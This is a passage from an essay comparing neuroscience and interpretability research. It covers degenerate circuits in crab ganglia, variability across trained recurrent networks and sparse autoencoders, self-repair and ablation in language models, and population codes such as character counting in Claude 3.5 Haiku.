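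Bernard's *f*ᵢ(*x*) can be a single function with different parameters for each individual, *F*(*x*, *p*ᵢ), so the notation doesn't imply that every animal needs its own theory. The twenty million simulated circuits all followed the same equations with different parameters. A general explanation is still possible as long as it doesn't depend on one set of parameter values.

### Telling similar circuits apart

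The 2004 simulation showed how many different circuits produce the rhythm, but Paclet and Duprat point out that it did not show whether those circuits are equivalent. Prinz and her co-authors had themselves suggested a stricter requirement, that the circuits also keep working under the chemical signals that constantly modify the real ganglion. Many of the simulated circuits might not meet it.

Powell and colleagues (2021) compared two real circuits that produce another stomach rhythm in crabs, the gastric mill rhythm. Experimenters can start this rhythm by stimulating the neuron MCN1 or by bathing the ganglion in the peptide CabPK. The two methods produce similar rhythms through different cellular and synaptic mechanisms. The two rhythms responded differently to the hormone CCAP but similarly to the sensory neuron GPR.

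This is surprising, because the hormone activates the same current in the same neuron during both rhythms, while the sensory neuron acts through different synapses in each. The three animals in the table show how both results are possible. Adding one unit to the first conductance raises the product to 24 in A but only to 18 in C, so the same change stops the rhythm in A but not in C. Halving the first conductance in A and the second in C reduces both products to 8, so different changes have the same effect. To predict the effect of a disturbance, a researcher has to know the rest of the circuit as well as where the disturbance acts.

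Powell and colleagues compared two states of the same ganglion, whereas Marder describes experiments comparing individual crabs. Researchers changed the temperature, acidity or potassium level and recorded the pyloric rhythm. All the crabs coped well with large changes, and differences between them appeared only when the changes were extreme enough to make the rhythm break down. Without those extreme changes, the crabs' circuits would have seemed alike.

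These studies point to a method for explaining circuits that vary. A researcher collects many working circuits, looks for relations that hold across them, such as the balance between fast and slow inhibition, and then tests the circuits under new conditions, as Paclet and Duprat require. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* estimates the full range of combinations of 31 parameters that fit data from the pyloric circuit, rather than testing only a grid of chosen values. Researchers can use this estimate to ask whether the working circuits form one connected region and which parameter changes compensate for which others.

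But working circuits may share a property only because of how the researchers found them. In the 2004 simulation, every pacemaker could burst by itself and every LP and PY neuron fired after inhibition, because Prinz and her co-authors had chosen the model neurons for these properties. The simulation therefore can't show whether the rhythm requires these properties. It gives better evidence that the rhythm depends on a weak synapse from LP to PY, since it also included circuits where this synapse was strong, and almost all of those circuits failed.

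### Training the same network many times

Researchers can easily collect many solutions from artificial networks by training the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights. Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step and so can retain information over time. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions to the same task. On several tasks, the solutions fell into a few types.

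Helson and Kumar (2025), in *Pursuit of biomarkers of brain diseases*, trained two recurrent networks to add up the last five entries in a series, where each entry was ten numbers. The networks performed about equally well, with average squared errors of 4.3 and 5.1. When Helson and Kumar connected the first network to the second network's readout, the error rose to 61 because the readout could not use the first network's normal activity. If the numbers had a variance of 1, answering zero every time would have given a smaller error, about 50.

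They conclude that researchers looking for signs of brain disease should compare each patient's recordings with that patient's earlier ones instead of comparing groups of patients with groups of healthy people. Swapping the two networks' readouts is weaker evidence that the networks solved the task differently, because the swap would ruin performance even if one network were an exact copy of the other with its units in a different order.

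Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem when they compared 3,400 networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. The tasks were to remember the latest input on several channels, compare two pulses separated by a delay, produce a wave of a given frequency, and track a position from speed and direction. They typically trained 50 networks on each version of a task, stopping when the networks reached a set accuracy, and compared them in three ways.

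They compared weights by renumbering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible and measuring the remaining difference. They compared dynamics by fitting a rule to each network that predicted its next state from its current one, then measuring how far apart the rules were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They compared behaviour by doubling the delay or the length of the trial and measuring how much the networks' errors varied.

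| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler wiring | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks require more feature learning, meaning that a network reshapes its internal features more during training instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Its weights then move further from their random starting values, which may be why the weights of networks trained on harder tasks differ more from one another. But fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a harder task. Researchers could therefore conclude that harder tasks make networks either less alike or more alike, depending on whether they compared only the weights or only the dynamics.

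Huang and colleagues found the effect of size while holding the amount of feature learning constant. In ordinary training, larger networks often do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike.

The behavioural measure is also fairly crude, because it would count networks as perfectly alike if they all failed equally badly, or if two had equally large errors in opposite directions. Still, the second row of the table shows that similar dynamics during training don't guarantee similar behaviour afterwards. Huang and colleagues suspect that networks with strong feature learning fit the training examples too closely.

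Lengthening a trial is one way to stress a network, but some differences appear only under other kinds of stress. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two simple recurrent networks with different connections but identical activity and output. Adding noise to the input did not reveal the difference. But when both networks began to learn a task, their outputs diverged, and only one went through a long plateau.

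A network with two weights, whose output is *a* × *b* × input, shows why this happens. Weights of 1 and 4 give the same output as weights of 2 and 2 for every input. But in standard training, each weight changes in proportion to the other, so their product initially changes at a rate proportional to *a*² + *b*². This sum is 17 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so the first network starts out learning about twice as fast. Learning reveals a difference that other tests miss, as the hormone did in the crab experiment.

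A property shared by many trained networks can also come from how the networks were sampled. Recurrent networks trained in the standard way often store information by settling into stable states, called fixed points. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that can be predicted from that of the earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the tasks by holding information in changing patterns of activity instead of fixed points, and some did better than the usual solutions under difficult new conditions. So even if every normally trained network in a large sample used fixed points, that would be evidence about the training method, not proof that the task requires them.

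### What recurs when the units don't

Researchers have looked for features that stay the same across training runs even when the individual components differ. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several different internal structures, but in most runs the units responsible for the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the others. The paper recommends checking several independent runs to separate robust features of a mechanism from features that appear in only one run.

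Researchers have studied this question in language models mostly with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activity that researchers hope will correspond to something recognisable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 features and used 64 at a time.

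Two features counted as a match if their directions were within about 46° of each other, which is close in a space with so many dimensions. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The unstable features mattered less individually, since removing a set of stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

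The unstable features did not recur individually, but the subspace they occupied did. The main directions of that subspace in one autoencoder accounted well for the unstable features in others. This can happen because the same space can be described with different sets of axes. For example, two surveyors can describe positions on the same map without sharing an axis if one measures distances north and east and the other measures distances north-east and north-west.

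Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a single plane. The autoencoders reliably recovered the other 80. They also recovered the plane, but the individual features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2. The unstable features there spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, a much looser constraint than a plane.

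All 96 autoencoders were also trained on the same copy of GPT-2, so the differences between them came from the tool, not the model. The experiment shows that a researcher could name a feature that another run of the same tool would not find, but it doesn't show what would recur if someone trained GPT-2 again. A convincing description of a feature doesn't guarantee that another run would find it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, yet automatic explanations of the features could still score highly.

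For algorithms, Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Tigges and colleagues and one by Merullo and colleagues. In these studies, language models' algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components carrying them out changed. This is encouraging, but successive stages of one training run are weaker evidence than separate runs, because each stage starts with the weights from the previous one.

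If components change while an algorithm or subspace stays the same, an explanation that names particular units has limited scope. Every lobster's stomatogastric ganglion has an LP neuron in the same place in the circuit, so an explanation can name that neuron and still apply to all lobsters, as long as it doesn't assign fixed strengths to all the neuron's synapses. Artificial networks trained from different starting weights have no such correspondence. Unit 40 in one network may have nothing to do with unit 40 in another, and even the best renumbering may not produce a match.

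The claim that unit 40 stores the first pulse in a comparison task can be true of one trained network, and a researcher can test it by ablating the unit. To explain how such networks generally solve the task, the researcher has to describe the role without the unit number, for example as "a group of units that holds the first pulse until the second arrives", and then check that separately trained networks contain such a group.

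Researchers still need the specific explanation alongside the more general one. Suppose fifty networks all hold the first pulse in this way, but one of them loses it when the delay doubles. What the fifty have in common can't explain why that one failed, so the researcher has to examine that network's units and weights.

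## Do artificial networks spread their work the way brains do?

A trained network is much easier to study than a brain. Researchers can read every activation, remove any component and run the same input again. They have found that some outputs depend on many weak contributions, as the direction of a monkey's reach does, while others depend on a handful of components.

### The vote count behind a token

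A language model's score for a possible next token is a sum of contributions from its neurons and attention heads, so it resembles the eleven-vote example. Contributions that raise the score are like votes for the token, and those that lower it are like votes against. Unlike the votes in that example, the contributions differ in size, and each component contributes to the score of every token in the vocabulary at once.

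Oskin (2026, *Through the Looking Glass*) counted these votes in a small language model with nearly the same design as GPT-2. The model has 46,080 components, each a neuron or one channel of an attention head. For a typical confident prediction, the votes for the predicted token added up to 21 times the net total, and the votes against it added up to 20 times the net total.

With so much cancellation, the number of components behind a prediction depends on how you count them. In the eleven-vote example, five supporters are enough to reach 90% of the net total of 5. Reaching 90% of the support takes all eight supporters, and reaching 90% of all votes cast takes ten of the eleven voters. In Oskin's model, the same three methods gave 53, 11,974 and 23,971 components for a typical prediction.

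Oskin prefers the smallest figure, arguing that the contributions that cancel come mostly from routine upkeep of the running total and don't support a rival token. But they still affect the result, since removing only one side of the cancellation would change the total. Counting alone therefore can't show which components matter, so Oskin also removed some. Removing the 13 largest contributors changed a typical prediction, whereas removing a similar number of random components almost never did.

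Conversely, eight well-chosen components were typically enough to produce the same token when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. Zeroing the others also removes the components that opposed the token, which weakens this result as evidence for a small mechanism. In the eleven-vote example, any one supporter is enough if the other ten voters abstain. The choice of components still mattered, since eight random components never reproduced the token and the eight largest contributors did so for only 7% of predictions.

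Many predictions had more than one such set. Searches that Oskin started from random components usually found another sufficient set, and in a fifth of cases the two sets had no members in common. These predictions are overdetermined, but to tell whether the sets are redundant or degenerate, a researcher would have to change the text and see whether their effects diverge.

Oskin found sufficient sets of 2 to 16 components in twelve models of up to 7 billion parameters that other groups had trained. But these sets depend on earlier components for their input. Tracing a prediction all the way back led to 1% to 3% of a model's components, which would be roughly 460 to 1,400 components in a model with 46,080.

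Which token a network predicts seems to depend mainly on how much support each candidate has. Oskin compared pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token still had net support, but the winner had more, typically by three to five logits.

### Between a sum and an average

The vote count is not a pure sum, because the model divides the running total by a measure of its overall size, *S*, before the readout:

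score = (sum of votes) / *S*

If every component doubled its output, *S* would double too and the scores would stay the same. In this respect the readout resembles the averaging in the superior colliculus, where dividing by the total activity cancels a general rise or fall in firing.

How closely the score resembles an average depends on what else is in the running total. Suppose ten components each add 1 in the direction that supports a token, and nothing else is present. The total in that direction and the overall size are both 10, so the score, which is the first divided by the second, is 1. Removing one component leaves 9 divided by 9, so the score doesn't change. Now suppose other components add 30 in an unrelated direction. The size becomes √(10² + 30²) = 31.6, and the score is 0.316. Removing one supporting component lowers the score to 0.287, a fall of 9%, which is close to the 10%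 a sum would give.

The division also has a different effect than in the colliculus, where it determines where the eyes land. A model's final normalisation divides every token's score by the same number, which changes the model's confidence but not the order in which it ranks the tokens. Models also normalise the running total before each layer uses it, and a change in scale there can alter what later components do.

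Normalisation can make a removal look less harmful than it is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this:

change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the component's own contribution

*S*′ is the size after the removal. Suppose a token's score is 12, a head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes *S*/*S*′ equal to 1.02. The change is then 0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27. The score falls by only about half the head's contribution, even though no other component has changed its output.

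Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average. The share depends on how the head is removed. For one head they examined closely, the running total always shrank when they set the head's output to zero, but only 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output on other text.

Working in a different setting, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) later attributed a much smaller share to normalisation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They measured the gap between the scores for "true" and "false", and rescaling adds less to a small gap than to a large score. With the same ratio of 1.02, a gap of 4 would grow by 0.08 and a score of 12 by 0.24. They also replaced a neuron's signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which does not necessarily shrink the running total.

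### Self-repair

When Oskin removed the 16 largest contributors to a prediction, the predicted token's score typically fell by only half of what they had contributed, because the remaining components changed their own contributions. This self-repair happens within a single run and with fixed weights, so it is more like the quick correction in the mouse premotor cortex than like reorganisation over days.

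Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, traced self-repair in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its score above the other name's. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of the name that the model is about to predict. After removing retrieval heads, Gupta and colleagues divided the effect on the gap between the two names into separate terms:

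remaining loss = contribution removed − reduction in suppression − response of other components − effect of normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other heads and neurons for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest.

They then compared six models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed enough retrieval heads to take away 0.5 logits. The table compares the smallest model with the largest.

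| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offset by reduced suppression | 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Offset by everything else | 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Remaining loss | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model did slightly better after the damage, while three quarters of the loss remained in the largest. One reason is that suppression normally takes away 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the damage can lift more suppression in the smallest. Gupta and colleagues suspect that small models favour the right name too strongly and then correct for it, but their evidence is only correlational.

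The trend also appeared in a second family of models, and when the retrieval heads were compressed instead of removed. The evidence comes from one simple task and older models. If the trend holds more widely, experiments on small models overestimate how well large ones tolerate damage.

Researchers first thought self-repair was a kind of backup. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of the model Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more, as if it were taking over. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without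 dropout, which randomly switches off units, so it had not learned self-repair from that technique.

Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text. The amount of repair varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss, so they doubted that it had a single explanation. They identified one common pattern, which they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

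Ahmad and colleagues argue that responses of this kind explain self-repair generally. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of this signal, λ, from +1 (its normal value) through 0 (neutral between true and false) to −1 (its value for the opposite answer). They measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

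contribution = *a* + γλ

Suppose *a* is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 normally, +1 when the signal is neutral, and −0.5, halfway between, when the signal is at half strength. The component, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, even when nothing is damaged. A researcher who compared only the normal and neutral cases would see a rise of 3 and might wrongly conclude that a backup had switched on.

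A dormant backup would instead stay at its resting level until the signal fell far enough. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to signal strength, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted each component's contribution at two other values, with a typical error of 9% of that component's range.

This is good evidence that much self-repair involves no special response to damage, but it is less clear that all of it works this way. Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one task and chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood. Rushing and Nanda's variable results might reflect many counterweights that respond to different signals, but someone would have to show this on ordinary text.

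Models that process images show similar compensation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block of the network with a disturbance of the same size that was unrelated to the block's computation. The compensation depended on the block's content, not on the size of the disturbance, as one would expect if later components respond to particular signals.

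If counterweights are the main explanation, the resemblance to the mouse premotor cortex is limited, because the silenced hemisphere recovered a lost plan, while a counterweight only subtracts less and restores no lost information. A closer parallel is damage to the auditory cortex, which Noda and colleagues suggest releases other neurons from inhibition, although that process took days.

### Selective units and the damage from losing them

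Neuroscientists find face-selective areas by comparing the brain's responses to faces with its responses to other images. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applies the same procedure to an artificial model whose units lie on a simulated sheet. Suppressing the top 10% of its face-selective units impaired face recognition, and stimulating 15% of them made the model report a face in nearly every image. The units' selectivity therefore predicted well what they did as a group.

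An influential earlier study had found selectivity to be a poor guide to the importance of single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three image-recognition networks. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

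A unit with an average activation of 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In one that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

Part of the explanation is how they measured damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit barely affects average accuracy, but reports severe damage to accuracy on particular classes. Removing a unit selective for beds, for example, greatly impaired recognition of bed-related classes. If a network distinguishes 1,000 classes and loses 50 percentage points of accuracy on one of them, its average falls by only 0.05 points.

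Another part of the explanation is that other units may do the same job as the one removed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that the conflicting results could come from removing only one unit at a time, and mentions a study in which removing units cumulatively made selectivity look beneficial. The face experiment also removed many units with the same preference at once.

Later results support both sides. According to Hu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty again found that selectivity poorly predicts importance. In the language model from *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, removing a single unit had almost no effect, but many units shared a direction of activity that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing that direction from all of them at once did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction.

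How widely a network spreads its work also depends on what it has learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on correctly labelled images and others on images with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. As the researchers removed units, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, the five that did best on new images also tolerated the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

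Training with dropout did not remove this difference. Networks that had memorised their labels tolerated the removal of units up to the fraction dropped out in training, then deteriorated quickly. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout with just enough redundant copies of its information to survive the losses that occur in training. A network that needs one copy and has three, for example, tolerates the loss of any two but fails when it loses all three.

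### Spare combinations of weights

In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) compared the redundancy of artificial networks with that of animal brains. They ranked the directions of a network's activity by the variance along each and measured how quickly it fell down the ranking. A steep fall suggests redundancy, because the activity uses only a few of the available directions.

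In the visual cortex of mice and macaques, the variance falls at least as fast as 1/*n*, so the tenth direction has at most about a tenth of the variance of the first. In zebrafish it falls more slowly, at roughly 1/*n*^0.7, so the tenth direction has about a fifth of the variance of the first. Marshall and Kirchner found that artificial networks were generally more like the zebrafish, but training with dropout moved them closer to the mammals. The comparison is rough because activity in the networks' later layers didn't follow such a simple curve.

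Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measured how much of what a network has learned is needed for its behaviour. They found the combinations of weight changes that most altered a trained network's outputs, rebuilt the network using only the most influential of these, and counted how many it took to recover the original performance. They call this number the behavioural recovery rank.

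A simple network shows why combinations of weights matter. Suppose the output is (*a* + *b*) × input, and both weights are 1. Removing either weight halves the output, but raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. One of the two independent directions in which the weights can change is therefore spare, even though neither weight is spare on its own.

Matveev and colleagues trained "student" networks of different widths to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Each additional neuron gave a student 21 more parameters. It raised the recovery rank by 10.8 while the student was narrower than the teacher, but by only 1.7 once the student was at least as wide, so most of the capacity added from then on was spare. However, methods that delete single weights or neurons had to keep more parameters as the student grew. Removing parts one at a time can therefore miss spare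 capacity as well as causes.

Their term "functional degeneracy" refers to weight changes that barely affect the output, which is closer to the mathematicians' use of "degeneracy" than to Edelman and Gally's. The experiments covered only small networks. In those that recognized handwritten digits, the recovery rank kept growing with width, though it remained a small fraction of the number of parameters.

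### Counting characters with a population code

Some text, such as old emails, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where a line will break, a language model has to know how many characters the line already contains. If the limit is 50 and the line has 42, there is room for a space and "tin", but a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model has to work out the count from tokens, which don't directly show their length in characters.

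In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. Using a method related to sparse autoencoders, they found ten features that each respond to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges get wider as the count rises.

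Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. In both cases, the relative activity of overlapping detectors indicates a position more precisely than any one detector could. The average activity for counts from 1 to 150 traces a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. In Perich's terms, the curve has an intrinsic dimensionality of 1 and an embedding dimensionality of about 6.

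They also tested whether the model uses this code. Removing the six-dimensional subspace strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activity in that subspace with its average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The later steps are also distributed. Several attention heads compare the current count with the line width, and each responds most strongly to a different number of remaining characters. Together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than one head could. The earlier step of building the curve also takes many heads, because no single head's output varies enough to produce all of it.

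The ten features are only partly comparable to neurons. They are directions found by a separate tool, which may have divided a continuous curve into convenient pieces. Only two or three are active for any given count, whereas most cells in motor cortex change their firing during every reach. The subspace and the heads that build it are therefore better evidence of a distributed code than the number of features.

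T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same code in openly available models. In each of three models, the preferred positions of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. The signal was usually clearest in the early to middle layers, later than in Claude. In the stronger models, three dimensions captured most of the variation. The evidence on the code is correlational. All the lines also had the same maximum width of 150 characters, which may partly explain the shape of the curve.

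GPT-2 XL predicted only 19.7% of the line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410M predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspect the difference comes from how much formatted text was in the models' training data.

T-Tech also connects the curve to work on arithmetic by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), who describe language models as using trigonometry to add. In such a code, a number is represented by an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adding to it turns the hand further. As with the character count, the number depends on several coordinates together.

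### Functions that depend on a few components

A distributed representation doesn't guarantee that a network can still do a task after losing a few components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five chosen attention heads of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B reduced its performance on arithmetic by about 60% and on school mathematics problems by about 41%, but reduced its general performance by only 1%. Removing five random heads had little effect on most tasks.

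Replacing the five heads' outputs with their averages did almost as much damage as setting them to zero. In Yavuz's experiment on capital cities, by contrast, only a steady signal from the neurons mattered. For arithmetic, the model seems to need the part of the heads' output that varies from one question to the next. But the experiment doesn't show that these heads do the calculation. They might pass the numbers on to many other components, like a relay that connects a large population of neurons to a muscle.

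Some components matter for nearly everything a model does, but most neurons are far less important. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling a handful of critical neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities. By contrast, disabling 1,000 random neurons in one part of a small Qwen model's MLP layers raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, only from 18.2 to 20.5.

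A neuron whose loss damages every ability may play a permissive role, as Nif does in a finch's song, and probably doesn't hold the information for all those abilities. Replacing the critical neurons' activity with its average would help to test this.

In the true-or-false task, by contrast, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of a specific verdict. Many later components adjusted that verdict, but their contributions were unequal. The vote count describes well how such contributions combine, but it doesn't imply that the votes are similar in size.

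The resemblance to population coding is strongest for the character count, where many heads build a representation that the model has been shown to use. Word categories provide good evidence that units can share a signal without any one of them being necessary. When retrieving a name, a small model tolerated damage well, but a large one tolerated much less. Arithmetic and true-or-false verdicts can depend heavily on a few heads or neurons, even when other components contribute.

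Brains also concentrate some of their work, since mice need a small area of motor cortex for some trained movements. Brains and language models differ more clearly in how they recover from damage. The songbirds recovered their songs within days, and the monkeys partly compensated for the loss of LIP within a single session. A language model with fixed weights compensates as far as it can during each run, but the remaining deficit will be the same each time it receives the same input with the same component missing.

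## Which of neuroscience's methods of explanation carry over to artificial networks?

Neuroscientists developed their methods on living tissue, which loses cells, reorganises after damage and never responds in quite the same way twice. Artificial networks are much easier to study because interventions on them are exact and reversible, and their weights stay fixed during use. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah adds that researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs and read the strength of every connection. A wiring diagram of a brain would not include those strengths.

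Better access doesn't guarantee that a method gives the right answer. Each of the six methods below rests on an assumption, and artificial networks meet some of these assumptions better than others.

| Method | Assumption | Does a network meet it? | What a researcher would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the pattern of errors | Rival explanations predict different errors | Usually | Write down the wrong answers each explanation predicts, then remove the component |
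| Remove parts jointly and by degrees | A damaged system still reveals how the intact one works | Only while activity stays near its normal range | Replace a group's activity with its activity on another input, and vary the strength |
| Explain by population variables | Given the variable, other details make no difference | Depends on the variable | Hold the variable fixed and change the rest of the activity |
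| Separate immediate from later effects | The rest of the system responds to the loss over time | Within a run, but not over days | Measure the loss with later components free to respond, then with them held fixed |
| Compare many individuals | The individuals are independent | Only if someone trained them separately | Retrain from new starting weights, or limit the claim to one model |
| Explain by the computation | Someone can state the computation without naming the parts | For simple tasks | Change an intermediate value and predict the new answer |

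### Predicting the wrong answers

The silencing experiment in the superior colliculus could distinguish three readouts because each predicted a different landing point for the eyes. The same approach works for a language model. Suppose a model adds 47 and 38, and a researcher suspects that certain attention heads carry the 1 from the units column to the tens. If they do, removing them should produce 75, which is 10 too low. If the heads instead hold a rough estimate of the total, removing them should produce near misses such as 83 or 88. A researcher who recorded only accuracy could not tell the two explanations apart, because all of these answers are wrong.

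This method suits networks better than animals. Ruff and colleagues needed many trials to see that their monkeys' reports fell into two clusters. A language model gives a probability for every next token in a single run, so a researcher can see whether removing part of the network has spread the probability over neighbouring answers or split it between two distant ones. Experiments that track only the difference between two names' scores discard most of this information.

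Researchers can also learn from the errors of intact networks. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends borrowing from psychophysics, which measures responses to controlled and often unnatural stimuli. It describes an experiment that tested image-recognition networks on pictures with mismatched shapes and textures, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture than on shape. Ordinary photographs would probably not have revealed this, because their shapes and textures usually match.

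Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have separated the study of behaviour too sharply from the study of mechanisms. In their view, the way a model breaks down can indicate that it uses a particular algorithm. But the same failure may fit more than one mechanism. A model with some heads removed might answer 75 to an addition problem because those heads worked out the carry, or because they passed the digits to another component that did.

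### Damage outside the normal range

The effects of removing two parts together are easier to interpret in an artificial network than in an animal. If a surgeon removes one brain area and then another several weeks later, the brain has already reorganised before the second operation. In a network with fixed weights, removing one component and then another has the same effect as removing both at once, and the researcher can restore them afterwards. The network also has no dying cells, scars or severed fibres that could confuse the result.

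It is difficult to choose a replacement for the missing activity. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 8 and 10. A later neuron subtracts this activation from 5 and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it is always silent in normal use. Zeroing the unit makes the later neuron output 5, so some of the resulting damage comes from a neuron that normally plays no part in the task. The finches that babbled when Nif was silent may have had a similar problem, since the sudden loss of input put HVC into a state it did not normally enter.

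Using normal values doesn't entirely solve this. If two units always have equal activations, replacing only one with its value from another input might produce 2 and 9, a combination that never occurs even though both values are common. Taking both values from that other input keeps them equal, but they may still not match the rest of the network's activations.

Weakening a signal gradually helps to detect such artefacts. In the first example, the silent neuron switches on only when the unit's activation falls below 5, which is outside the unit's normal range. If the damage also begins there, the researcher has reason to suspect that the damage is weak evidence about normal operation.

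### Population variables and single units

In a transformer, the residual stream is a population variable that meets the requirement of conditional irrelevance exactly. It is the running total of what earlier components have added, and later layers receive only this total, so it makes no difference to them which head added what. But the residual stream is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To explain an output by one or two directions within it, a researcher has to show that the rest of the stream doesn't affect that output.

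The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a good test case. A researcher could hold fixed the activity that represents the count, the line width and the length of the next word, replace all other activity with activity from another text, and check whether the model still breaks the line in the same place.

Theories of population coding carry over less well where they depend on noise. Neurons in a brain are noisy, so averaging over many that carry the same signal makes it more reliable. An artificial network produces almost exactly the same activations each time it receives the same input, so this reason for sharing a signal doesn't apply unless training added noise, as dropout does. When many units in a network share a signal, researchers should look for another explanation first.

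Single units can still be informative. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that surprisingly few biological details determine what individual neurons respond to. The two they emphasise are that firing rates can't be negative and that firing uses energy.

Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, *x* and *y*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. One neuron could represent *x* and the other *y*, or both neurons could mix the two quantities, with activities (*x* + *y*)/√2 and (*x* − *y*)/√2. A readout can recover both quantities from either code. If we measure energy as the sum of the squared activities, both codes also use the same amount on average, 0.67.

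Now suppose that activity can't be negative. Each neuron then needs a baseline activity of 1 in the separate code and 1.41 in the mixed code, which raises average energy use to 2.67 and 4.67, respectively. A brain that has to save energy should therefore use neurons that each represent one quantity. But this advantage depends on the task. If extreme values of *x* and *y* never occur together, the mixed neurons can have lower baselines and may even use less energy.

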